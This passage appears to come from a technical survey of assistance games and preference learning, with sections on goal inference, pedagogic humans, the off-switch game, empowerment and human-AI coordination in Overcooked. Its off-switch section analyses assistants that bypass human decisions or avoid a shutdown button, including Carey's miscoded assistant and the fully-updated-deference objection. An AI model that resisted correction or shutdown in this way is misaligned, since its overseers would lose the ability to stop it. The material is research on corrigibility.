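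Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function. For any pair that fits her behaviour, running the planner on the reward function reproduces that behaviour. A few more lines of code turn the behaviour into the explanation in which she wants nothing, or the one in which she is rewarded for whatever she does. These two explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest one. The soup-hating explanation is about as short as the sensible one, because it only reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner reverse it back.

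Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the shortest one. A full account of a person's biases would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The sign reversal does not depend on this conjecture and would by itself make an assistant dangerous.

The main reply is that a designer can build in some of the assumptions people use to judge one another. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. One approach Armstrong and Mindermann consider promising starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational person. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant considers only the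 biases its designer has listed. Because it updates its beliefs as it helps, it can also focus on the uncertainties that affect its next decision. De Peuter and Kaski also cite work by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which found that a bias can make behaviour more informative about a person's goal, provided the assistant models the bias correctly.

Experimenters usually avoid the problem by assigning the goal themselves. If they pay participants for each point, they can compare the assistant's inference with a known answer. This also relies on a normative assumption, that participants want the money, but few people would dispute it. It is much less clear how to obtain such an answer for people's own goals.

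### People who teach and people who don't

A designer who knows that people are roughly rational still has to decide whether to assume they are teaching the assistant. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the pedagogic human and the pragmatic assistant with a literal human, who simply does the task, and a literal assistant, which assumes that is all she is doing. In the paper, the pedagogic human tailors her teaching to the literal assistant.

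In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a destination and infers whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal human takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic one always takes the grass. If it is not, both take the pavement. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and that crossing the grass later will earn the robot 3 if it is allowed and lose 1 if it is not. After seeing her on the pavement, a literal robot gives the grass a one-third chance of being allowed and crosses it, for an expected reward of $\frac{1}{3}(3) - \frac{2}{3}(1) = \frac{1}{3}$. A pragmatic robot is certain that the grass is forbidden and stays off it. The expected rewards are:

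| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1 | 1.5 |
| Literal human | 1 | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the same ranking holds in any game with a shared reward:

$$U(\text{ped.}, \text{prag.}) \ge U(\text{ped.}, \text{lit.}) \ge U(\text{lit.}, \text{lit.}) \ge U(\text{lit.}, \text{prag.})$$

The first entry in each bracket describes the human and the second describes the robot. The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is a best response to the human it expects. The middle one holds because the pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does. So a robot that mistakes a literal person for a teacher never does better than one that mistakes a teacher for a literal person. But these mistakes involve different people, so a designer can't use this comparison to decide which robot to build. In the grass example,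 the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than a third of people teach.

Their evidence from real behaviour is less favourable to pragmatic robots. It comes from an experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues in which 60 people recruited online crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned two cents for each point they scored. The experimenters told the other group that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. Each robot inferred the reward function from the route.

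With simulated teachers, the pragmatic robot was more accurate than the literal one. With the real participants who were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate, though the difference was not significant. This is partly because people differ, and the pedagogic model fitted only 70% of them better than the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. In another simulation, people mixed the two styles from one action to the next. Accuracy was 97% when everyone had the same average mixture, but fell to 90% when each person had their own.

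This does not explain the whole result, since the pragmatic robot would have beaten the literal one even at 90%. The participants must have departed from the model in other ways that the researchers did not identify. A model that predicted the participants' actions much better did not help the pragmatic robot either. Milli and Dragan show that a better predictor can even be worse at inferring goals. In their example, nine observations involve two goals and three actions. Only the middle action is ambiguous, appearing once with the first goal and twice with the second.

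| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the middle action under goal 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of the middle action under goal 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Likelihood of all the actions, relative to model 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Probability assigned to all the correct goals | 0.125 | 0.148 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, yet it treats the middle action as uninformative, even though two times out of three that action indicated goal 2. The example depends on a prior that gives the goals equal odds, although goal 2 accounts for six of the nine observations. With the right prior, model 1 would do better on both measures. But designers rarely know the right prior, so the warning still applies.

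Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its model is accurate, and so gives them more control over the outcome. Their block-building game shows how this can be compatible with Milli and Dragan's result. The table gives the probability of building the right shape for two values of $b$, the robot's initial belief that the human wants the low shape. It assumes that the pragmatic robot treats every block placed at the side as a signal for the low shape.

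| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| $b = 0.30$, human teaches | 70% | 100% |
| $b = 0.30$, human is literal | 70% | 65% |
| $b = 0.05$, human teaches | 95% | 100% |
| $b = 0.05$, human is literal | 95% | 52.5% |

At these beliefs, the literal robot always builds the tall L. The pragmatic robot lets people ask for the low shape but misreads some people who want the L. At $b = 0.30$, the pragmatic robot does better if more than one person in seven teaches, but at $b = 0.05$ it does better only if about nine in ten do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are right about control, but an assistant that responds strongly to signals will also respond to accidental ones.

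### When the assistant should let itself be switched off

Misjudging a tea drinker does little harm if she can stop the assistant. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an assistant would let her. The assistant has a plan worth $U$ to the human but is unsure of $U$. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, she allows the plan with probability $\pi_H(U)$ and otherwise switches the assistant off. The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

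$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi_H(U)\, U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U], 0\}$$

A rational human allows the plan exactly when $U$ is at least 0, so waiting avoids the bad outcomes without losing the good ones. $\Delta$ is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks the plan could be either good or bad. For example, suppose the plan is worth 4 with probability 0.8 and loses 10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 1.2, while waiting for a rational human has an expected value of 3.2.

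A human who makes mistakes reduces the value of waiting. If she makes the wrong choice with probability $\epsilon$ in either case, waiting is worth $3.2 - 5.2\epsilon$, so the assistant waits only if $\epsilon$ is below 38%. An assistant that gives the bad outcome a probability of 1% tolerates an error rate of only 2.5%. If it is certain that the plan is good, it will bypass her whenever she might make any mistake at all. For a normally distributed belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition:

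$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi_H'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi_H'$ measures how much her decision depends on the plan's value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The assistant waits when it is uncertain enough and she is reliable enough for the first term to exceed the second. Designers can't simply make the assistant very uncertain, because it then achieves less value for her, and the loss grows with the number of plans it can choose from.

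Later work has extended the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that for any belief and any pattern of human error, the assistant's choice depends on just five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model several kinds of bounded rationality and find that the assistant must still be uncertain about the human's preferences to leave its off switch alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases in which the human and the assistant see different things. If the human knows everything the assistant knows, it always has reason to defer. If she doesn't, giving her more information can make it defer less.

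All of these results assume that the assistant has the right model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example where it does not. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ and a safe one is worth 1, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the assistant compute $2 + 52\theta$ instead. It then prefers the risky action whatever the human says and whatever it believes about $\theta$. The error coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5% of cases, and the human then loses 50. This reduces her expected reward by 2.5, which is more than she can gain in the other cases.

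A shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty assistant expects to lose reward by obeying it. Carey then hard-codes the assistant to obey. The human can now order the safe action and, if the assistant ignores her, shut it down, for an expected reward of $0.9(1) + 0.1(0) = 0.9$. But if the assistant can avoid the situation in which the shutdown button works, it does so, and the expected reward is negative again. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Making it indifferent to shutdown works only if avoiding the button reduces its reward, since even a tiny benefit would lead it to avoid the button.

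A related objection applies even if the assistant is programmed correctly. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, points out that an uncertain assistant may do better to learn what it can from people than to obey them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as the reply of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a version of the problem, in which an assistant with other sources of information may disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

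Defenders of assistance games reply that if the human model is correct and the prior includes the true goal, it is harmless for the assistant to stop deferring, because it does so only when it knows what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar point with a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. Defenders say the real problem is a misspecified model or prior, and that misspecification affects other methods too. Critics answer that an off switch exists precisely for cases where the designers got something wrong.

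In the example of the swapped tins, the woman makes three mistakes and then tells the assistant to stop making coffee. Suppose the assistant thinks she would always say this if she wanted tea, and would say it by mistake 1% of the time if she wanted coffee. Her instruction then multiplies the odds that she wants tea by 100. If the assistant assumed $\beta = 1$, its belief in tea rises from 5% to 83%, and it stops. If it assumed $\beta = 5$, the belief rises only to about one in 33,000, and it keeps making coffee. Both assistants started out uncertain and updated correctly according to their models, so initial uncertainty did not protect her.

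*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override hinders an agent whatever its goal, and calls deference from uncertainty the strongest reply. It says the reply requires, among other things, calibrated uncertainty and a human whose interventions are rational enough to be informative, and that this last condition rests on the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. Other researchers want deference that does not depend on learning the goal correctly. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, together with an incentive for the assistant to keep it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of utilities that guarantee corrigible behaviour in an adapted off-switch game. The guarantee does not rely on the assistant's uncertainty, but it still requires the real system to implement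 those utilities correctly.

### Testing a human model before relying on it

Simulated users are easy to run, and researchers can design them to break the assistant's assumptions. Dieckow and Murena tested an assistant that starts without knowing how a user behaves and uses her responses to estimate her habits and her willingness to take advice. When simulated users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, it did as well as an assistant that knew in advance how they behaved. With a user who acted at random, it did about as well as an assistant that always recommended the best route. This result is encouraging, but the test was not severe, because random behaviour has no pattern that could lead the assistant to a confident mistake. Milli and Dragan's comparison is more informative because it used the same robots with real and simulated teachers. The robot that did better in simulation lost its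 advantage with people.

Together, these results suggest several checks that a builder can run:

- **Recover known goals.** Give real people assigned goals and measure how often the assistant identifies them. Good predictions of their actions are not enough.
- **Look at individuals.** Fit the model to each person separately, since an average can hide a group whom the assistant consistently misunderstands.
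- **Use the wrong human on purpose.** Run the assistant with people who teach, people who don't, people who ignore advice and people who repeat the same mistake. Compare the results with what they achieve alone.
- **Start from a false belief.** Make the assistant confident of the wrong goal and count how many corrections it takes to change course. Test the off switch in the same state.
- **Run a trial period.** Have the assistant follow instructions at first, and let it act on its own only if its model predicts them well. Carey attributes this idea to Milli and colleagues and shows how it can fail. If the assistant cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, it will record perfect predictions and then take the bad one, so someone else should record what the human actually did.

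## Isolating preference learning

An assistant that learns a human's goal while it works has to plan for what it might learn next, which makes its problem hard even when the human's behaviour is fixed. A designer can avoid this difficulty by putting all the learning first. The human demonstrates the task or gives feedback, the assistant infers her goal, and then it acts alone. According to *Human AI collaboration*, an online essay about the subproblems of assistance games, people who talk about progress on "the CIRL agenda" usually mean this approach, which reduces the game to a single-agent problem and learns preferences from comparisons or demonstrations.

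### Acting on the average reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this arrangement as an apprenticeship game with two phases. In the learning phase, the human and the assistant take turns. In the deployment phase, the assistant acts without her. It gets no more evidence about $\theta$, so its belief $b$ stays the same until the game ends. The expected return of any policy it might follow is then

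$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t; \theta)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar{R}(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad \bar{R}(s,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R(s, a; \theta)$$

The two sides are equal because the course of events no longer depends on $\theta$, so averaging over goals first or last gives the same result. The assistant should therefore act as if the average reward function $\bar{R}$ were the true one, which makes deployment an ordinary MDP.

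Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the mean of $\theta$. This is equivalent to averaging the reward if the reward is linear in $\theta$, as it is in their examples. In the kitchen, the rewards can be averaged even though nothing lies halfway between a sandwich and a soup. An assistant that gives the sandwich a probability of 3/5 should act as if a sandwich were worth 0.6 and a soup 0.4.

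Inverse reinforcement learning fits this pattern. If the human demonstrates the task as an expert would, the assistant's best response is to use inverse reinforcement learning to form a belief about the reward function, then maximise the average reward under that belief. Some researchers once hoped to do this for human values as a whole. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes a "very naive sketch" of such a plan. Developers would run inverse reinforcement learning on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI system to maximise the resulting reward function. People saw many problems with the plan at the time, and the 2016 paper discussed in the post-mortem responded to some of them.

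RLHF fits the pattern less exactly. The fitted reward function serves as $\bar{R}$, but it is usually a single best guess instead of an average over a belief, and developers can collect new comparisons and repeat the process. Learning phases can also combine several kinds of evidence. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job* (2025) describes a method by Bıyık and colleagues in which a robot first forms a belief from demonstrations and then asks the user which of several options she prefers.

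### The office-supplies game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the two phases with a game small enough to solve completely. A human and an assistant make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Only the human knows $\theta$. She goes first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The assistant sees what she made and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

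By the theorem, the assistant needs only the mean of its belief about $\theta$, $m$. Its three options are worth $90(1-m)$, 50 and $90m$ on average, so it should make 50 of each item if $m$ lies between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise 90 of whichever item looks more valuable. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below one third. When the assistant sees two staples, $m$ is 1/6, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 75 on average.

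The following totals are calculated from the rules of the game, not quoted from the paper. An assistant that learns nothing has $m = 1/2$ and makes 50 of each item, for a reward of 50. The human makes two of the item she prefers, which is worth 3/4 on average, so she adds 1.5 and the expected total is 51.5.

Now suppose the assistant watches the human first and assumes she is an expert who ignores the assistant. She makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. After seeing two staples, the assistant's mean estimate of $\theta$ is 1/4, so it makes 90 staples, worth 67.5 on average. The paperclip case is symmetric. Including the human's two items, the expected total rises to 69.0.

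The human can do better by considering how the assistant will respond. An expert would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 1/2, so an assistant that sees one of each makes 50 of each. For $\theta$ below 1/2, she is therefore choosing between these totals:

$$\underbrace{2(1-\theta) + 90(1-\theta)}_{\text{two staples}} = 92(1-\theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{1 + 50}_{\text{one of each}} = 51$$

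At $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so making one of each costs her 0.02 at once. But after two staples the assistant would make 90 more, for a total of 46.92, whereas after one of each the total is 51. The two options break even at $\theta = 41/92$, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should make one of each for any $\theta$ from 41/92 to 51/92, which is the range that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report for the optimal equilibrium. The expected total is

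$$2\int_0^{41/92} 92(1-\theta)\, d\theta + \frac{10}{92} \cdot 51 \approx 63.73 + 5.54 = 69.27$$

If the assistant knew $\theta$, the human could make whatever she liked best and the assistant would choose perfectly, for a total of 69.28.

| What the assistant learns | Value of the human's items | Value of the assistant's items | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.50 | 50.00 | 51.5 |
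| what an expert demonstration shows | 1.50 | 67.50 | 69.0 |
| what the best joint policy shows | 1.49 | 67.78 | 69.27 |
| the exact value of $\theta$ | 1.50 | 67.78 | 69.28 |

The assistant follows the same policy in the second and third rows. After two staples from the teaching human, its mean estimate is 0.22 instead of 0.25, and it still makes 90 staples. All the improvement comes from the human, who has learned to use an action that an expert would almost never take. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude more generally that demonstrating like an expert need not be the human's best response to an assistant that expects expert demonstrations. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to break the assumption that inverse reinforcement learning relies on. The human can also teach too much. If she made one of each for every $\theta$ between one third and two thirds, the total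 would fall to 68.1, less than an expert achieves.

### When learning first is cheap

Communicating during deployment could not raise the total above 69.28, so learning first lowers it by at most about 0.01 in this game. The human knows her preference from the start, and nothing that happens later changes what the assistant should make. The assistant has three options, so it only needs to know which of three ranges contains $\theta$, and she can signal the range with her three actions. Her own two items are also worth so little compared with the assistant's ninety that she loses little by using them as a signal.

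Small changes to the game can make an expert demonstration useless to the assistant. Suppose the assistant could make 68 of each item instead of 50. If an expert made two staples, the assistant's mean for $\theta$ would be 1/4, and it would expect 90 staples to be worth 67.5, less than the 68 it could get by making 68 of each. It would therefore make 68 of each whatever she did, and the expected total would be 69.5, the same as if it had not watched. If she made two staples only when $\theta$ was below 1/4, two paperclips only when it was above 3/4, and one of each otherwise, the expected total would be 74.75, close to the 74.88 that the pair could earn if the assistant knew $\theta$. But neither player would reach this policy alone, because each is already playing a best response to the other.

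Better teaching would recover that loss, but only if the human has a convenient way to reveal her goal in time. Otherwise, the average reward hides how much the assistant would gain by asking her. For example, one assistant might be certain that $\theta$ is 1/2, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both have a mean of 1/2, so both make 50 of each. No answer from the human would help the first assistant, but a single question could raise the second's reward from 50 to 90, so asking would be worth giving up almost 40 units of reward. Neither can ask once the learning phase is over, so they act the same way.

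### Teaching a robot to navigate

For longer demonstrations, a planner cannot simply compare three actions, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed an approximate way to compute what a teaching human should do. They assume that the reward is a sum of state features, such as closeness to certain points on a map, with weights given by $\theta$. The robot uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, treating the human as noisily optimal and looking for weights that would account for the features along her path.

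The teacher works backwards from this. She first calculates $\phi_\theta$, the feature totals that the robot would expect on average from someone with her true goal. She then picks a path $\tau$ whose own totals, $\phi(\tau)$, are close to these, without giving up too much reward:

$$\tau^H = \arg\max_\tau\; \phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how much reward she will give up to be informative. Suppose a map has two hills, worth 1 and 0.8 per turn. The robot would expect someone with these preferences to spend five turns on the higher hill and four on the lower. An expert walks straight to the higher hill and stays for nine turns, earning 9. A teacher might spend four turns on the higher hill and three on the lower, losing some time walking between them and earning 6.4. The squared distance from the expected totals is 32 for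 the expert's path and 2 for the teacher's, so the rule selects the teacher's path if $\eta$ is above about 0.09.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated human who steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the turns. The robot then started from a random position and steered itself. They randomly drew 500 sets of reward parameters and used each for both an expert and an instructive demonstration, in versions of the task with 3 and 10 features. They mainly measured the robot's regret against a robot that knew the true parameters. They also measured how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones and how much the paths predicted from the two differed.

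The instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures ($p < 0.0001$). In one example, the expert went directly to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond its location. In the instructive demonstration, the demonstrator visited both areas of high reward, and the robot estimated the rewards much more accurately. The advantage on the two secondary measures was larger with 3 features than with 10, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take as a sign that fewer parameters are easier to teach.

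They also varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees. If it expects perfect behaviour, many different rewards lead to the same path, so the human cannot show it which one she means. Similarly, she cannot correct the block-building robot that assumes she is an expert working alone.

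The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret her. In Milli and Dragan's terms, the experiment compares a pedagogic human with a literal one, each working with a literal robot, and the result agrees with their ranking. It shows how much a person could gain by teaching well, but because the teacher was simulated, it can't show whether people would teach this way.

### What a separate learning phase rules out

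Rohin Shah explained the differences between the two approaches on the podcast TalkRL in 2022. In what he calls reward learning, one module estimates what the human wants and another acts on the estimate. In assistance, a single module does both, so its plans can depend on what it expects to learn later. Shah's 2020 paper comparing the approaches showed that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game in which all communication comes before any action.

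In one example, a robot must bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the crust is the same for all three. An assistant makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks which filling she wants and finishes the pie. A reward learner cannot form this plan because it has to finish learning her preferences before it starts baking.

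To measure the difference, suppose Alice gets home in an hour, making the crust takes an hour, and filling and baking the pie takes another. The right pie is worth 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per hour, and a wrong one is worth nothing.

| Plan | Pie ready after | Chance of the right pie | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| guess the filling now | 2 hours | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| wait for Alice, ask, then start | 3 hours | 1 | 0.73 |
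| make the crust, ask, then add the filling | 2 hours | 1 | 0.81 |

Separate phases also make it hard to know which questions are worth asking. Shah imagines a household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function before it starts work. It asks when she likes to eat dinner, which is reasonable. Later it asks what colour she would paint her house, and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. Every answer gives it information about her reward function, but most will never affect what it does. Suppose answering a question reduces her reward by 0.05 because it takes time, and there is a 2% chance that the answer will ever matter. Asking now reduces her reward by 0.05, whereas waiting until the matter comes up reduces it by 0.001 on average. To make this comparison, the robot has to know what it is likely to do in future, which the other module determines.

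Shah's remaining example is a robot that learns by watching while it works. It starts with something obviously useful, such as putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher. When it sees the human collecting ingredients for a pie, it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner could watch her bake one pie and then help with the next, but it couldn't learn and help within the same episode.

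An assistant that acts while it learns influences the evidence it receives. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, studied an assistant that announces its policy at the start of each episode, before the human chooses hers. In a maze, the human walks to a target unknown to the assistant, which controls the routes available to her by unlocking doors. If one corridor leads to two possible targets, the assistant can't tell which one she wants from her walk along it. By unlocking a shortcut to one of them, it can infer her target from the route she chooses.

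Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that some environments are ideal for learning a human's reward if she responds optimally and the assistant observes her full policy. In experiments with mazes and random MDPs, their assistant estimated the reward much better than standard inverse reinforcement learning, in which every demonstration takes place in the same environment. This advantage depends on the assistant's ability to change what the human's actions achieve, so an assistant with little influence over the human's environment would learn little more than a passive observer.

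### Reasons to keep the phases apart

Shah compares optimal agents. He said on TalkRL that the paper examines whether optimal behaviour is what we want, not how to obtain it in practice. *Human AI collaboration* calls assistance games "extremely intractable" and says that deep reinforcement learning struggles to learn preferences and coordination at the same time. A designer may therefore have to choose between a two-phase assistant that works and an integrated one that nobody can train. Laidlaw and colleagues' later results in Minecraft weaken this argument, but integrated training still requires a model of the human, while a reward learner can start from recorded comparisons.

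A separate reward function is also easier to test. Before letting an assistant act, its developers can check the function against held-back comparisons, and they can reuse it with a better planner. Combining inference with planning makes it harder to tell whether a bad action came from a wrong belief about the goal or from a poor plan. A reward learner that receives all its feedback before it acts also cannot shape the evidence, unlike the assistant that disguised a computer to find out what its owner preferred. However, such a learner ignores any later evidence, including evidence that its reward function is wrong.

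Designers can recover part of the loss by alternating between learning and acting. In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job*, a robot that planned its interactions with the user over a long collaboration reduced the burden on the user by 12–20% in simulated manipulation tasks and by 23% on a physical conveyor, compared with the best alternative tested. Some repeated problems need no planning. Fickinger and colleagues describe a result by Chan and colleagues (2019) about a human who suggests one of several options in every round. If she is more likely to suggest the best option than any other, an assistant that always picks the most frequent suggestion so far has finite expected regret, however many rounds they play.

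Finally, an assistant trained in two phases doesn't have to behave in two phases. Shah distinguishes how developers train a system from what it does afterwards, and points out that learning from human feedback can produce both kinds of assistant. If raters evaluate whole conversations and prefer a chatbot that asks which filling they want before writing a recipe, RLHF can train it to ask. Shah's objections therefore apply fully to a system that estimates one person's goal and then stops learning from her, but only partly to a chatbot whose developers have finished collecting ratings.

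### Helping without inferring the goal

Reward learning and assistance both need a set of possible goals. Inference is difficult when there are many of them or when it is hard to say what they are, and an assistant cannot infer a goal that its designer left out. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant should instead increase the human's ability to control her environment. They added a term to the assistant's reward:

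$$R(s) = R_{\text{original}}(s) + c\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

$R_{\text{original}}$ covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of the new term. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the assistant's estimate of the human's empowerment in her present state $s_h$. In information theory, empowerment is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about the state they lead to:

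$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(a;\, s' \mid s)$$

If the effects of a person's actions are fully predictable, her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can bring about. Suppose a cook is about to take one jar, and the assistant can unlock either a cupboard with eight different jars or one with two. Unlocking the larger cupboard gives her 3 bits of empowerment and unlocking the smaller one gives her 1, so the assistant unlocks the larger without having to know what any of the jars are for. The approach also avoids the problem of separating a person's goals from her biases, which is impossible from behaviour alone, because it infers neither.

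Calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation, so Du and colleagues used a simpler substitute, which a NeurIPS reviewer described as the variance of the outcomes the human could reach within a given time. In a simple grid world, the method did better than assistants that infer goals. In a spacecraft-landing game, it did better than an earlier method for shared autonomy, in which a person and a machine steer together. Du and colleagues also ran a study with human users. The NeurIPS meta-review of *AvE* (2020) recommended the paper but noted that the test environments were simplistic and that the method assumes low and uniform noise.

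The assumption about noise matters because variance measures how widely the outcomes are spread, whatever the cause. If a person's vehicle slides randomly on ice, its possible positions vary a lot although she controls none of them. Even without noise, variance can rank options differently from empowerment. Two positions ten metres apart have a variance of 25, while six positions one metre apart have a variance of about 2.9, even though the six give her more choice.

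Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, looked for an estimate of empowerment that would work in more complex environments. Their method uses contrastive successor representations. A successor representation summarises which states are likely to follow from the present one. Contrastive training teaches a neural network to distinguish states that followed a given action from states picked at random. If knowing the human's action makes this much easier, the action must strongly influence what happens later, and the assistant receives a higher reward. Myers and colleagues proved that the representations estimate a form of empowerment similar to the one in earlier work. Their assistant outperformed earlier methods on synthetic benchmarks, and their method scaled to Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together.

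*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), by Ellis, Myers and colleagues, extends the approach to language models. An assistant that aims to empower a programmer would probably complete the routine parts of a program and stop where she has a real decision to make. An assistant that tries to predict the finished program would continue past that point and make the decision for her.

An assistant that maximises empowerment doesn't need to know the person's goal, but it also ignores what it could easily have learned about that goal. If the cook wants a jar from the smaller cupboard 90% of the time, an assistant that knows this helps her nine times out of ten, while one that unlocks the larger cupboard because it offers more options helps only once. Empowerment also counts options that she would never choose or that would harm her. It gives the assistant no reason to finish a task, either.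 A completed soup leaves her with fewer meals she could still make, so an assistant that considered only her options would leave the ingredients on the counter. The approach therefore suits tasks in which the person does the last part herself. In principle, it also gives an assistant a reason to leave its off switch alone even if it is certain of her goal, because a person who can stop the assistant controls more of what happens. It is unclear whether a learned estimate of empowerment would reliably capture this.

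### More than one person

Inferring goals becomes harder when an assistant serves several people, because they may gain by misleading it. Suppose two people in the office-supplies game report their values of $\theta$, and the assistant acts on the average. Ann's true value is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.3. If both are honest, the average is 0.45, so the assistant makes 50 of each item, which is worth 50 to each person. If Ann claims a value of 1, the average becomes 0.65 and the assistant makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 54 to her and 27 to Ben. Fickinger and colleagues applied a theorem from voting theory to show that the problem is general. When the assistant's actions matter much more to people than their own demonstrations, a deterministic method can give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do only if it limits the outcome to two possibilities or lets one person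 choose. In their simulations, a person gave a misleading demonstration to an assistant that used inverse reinforcement learning, but she had a reason to do so only when the other person's preferences were very different from hers. Fickinger and colleagues also found that people have less incentive to mislead if their demonstrations have real consequences, because anyone who demonstrates a false preference then gets the results of that choice.

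## Isolating coordination

Learning first and acting later keeps the hidden goal but removes the need for two players to work together. A designer can instead tell both players the goal, which leaves only the problem of finding a pair of strategies that fit each other. If both players also see the whole state of the world, computing such a pair is comparatively easy, because a planner who controlled both would face an ordinary MDP, though the difficulty remains that no one controls both players.

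Suppose a human and an assistant carry trays towards each other along a narrow corridor. Each can keep to their own left or their own right. They earn 1 if they pass and 0 if they collide:

| | Assistant keeps left | Assistant keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Human keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Human keeps right | 0 | 1 |

Keeping left and keeping right are equally good conventions, and knowing the goal does not help the players choose between them. If a developer trains two copies of an assistant together, they will settle on one convention and pass each other safely every time. The choice depends on chance, such as the random numbers that initialise their neural networks. If a second developer does the same and the two developers swap partners, each new pair has an even chance of colliding, although every player had a perfect record in training. Longer tasks contain many such choices. With ten independent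 choices, the chance that two separately trained players agree on all of them is $1/2^{10}$, or one in 1,024.

Researchers call training with copies of oneself self-play. They call the task of working with an unfamiliar partner, without any practice together, zero-shot coordination.

### Overcooked

Self-play had produced programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued that it would not produce good partners for humans, because a human's mistakes help an AI opponent but hurt an AI partner. In their competitive example, the AI player picks the option that guarantees it at least 3 points, and a human opponent's mistake raises its score to 7. In the cooperative example, the AI player aims for the 8 points it could earn with a perfect partner, but a human partner's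 mistake leaves it with 1, the worst result in the game.

To test the argument, they built a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks on a grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. Both cooks know the recipe and see the whole kitchen. The five kitchen layouts make coordination difficult in different ways. In one, the cooks keep colliding in a cramped room. Another is a ring, so they have to agree on which direction to walk. In a third, neither cook can serve a dish alone.

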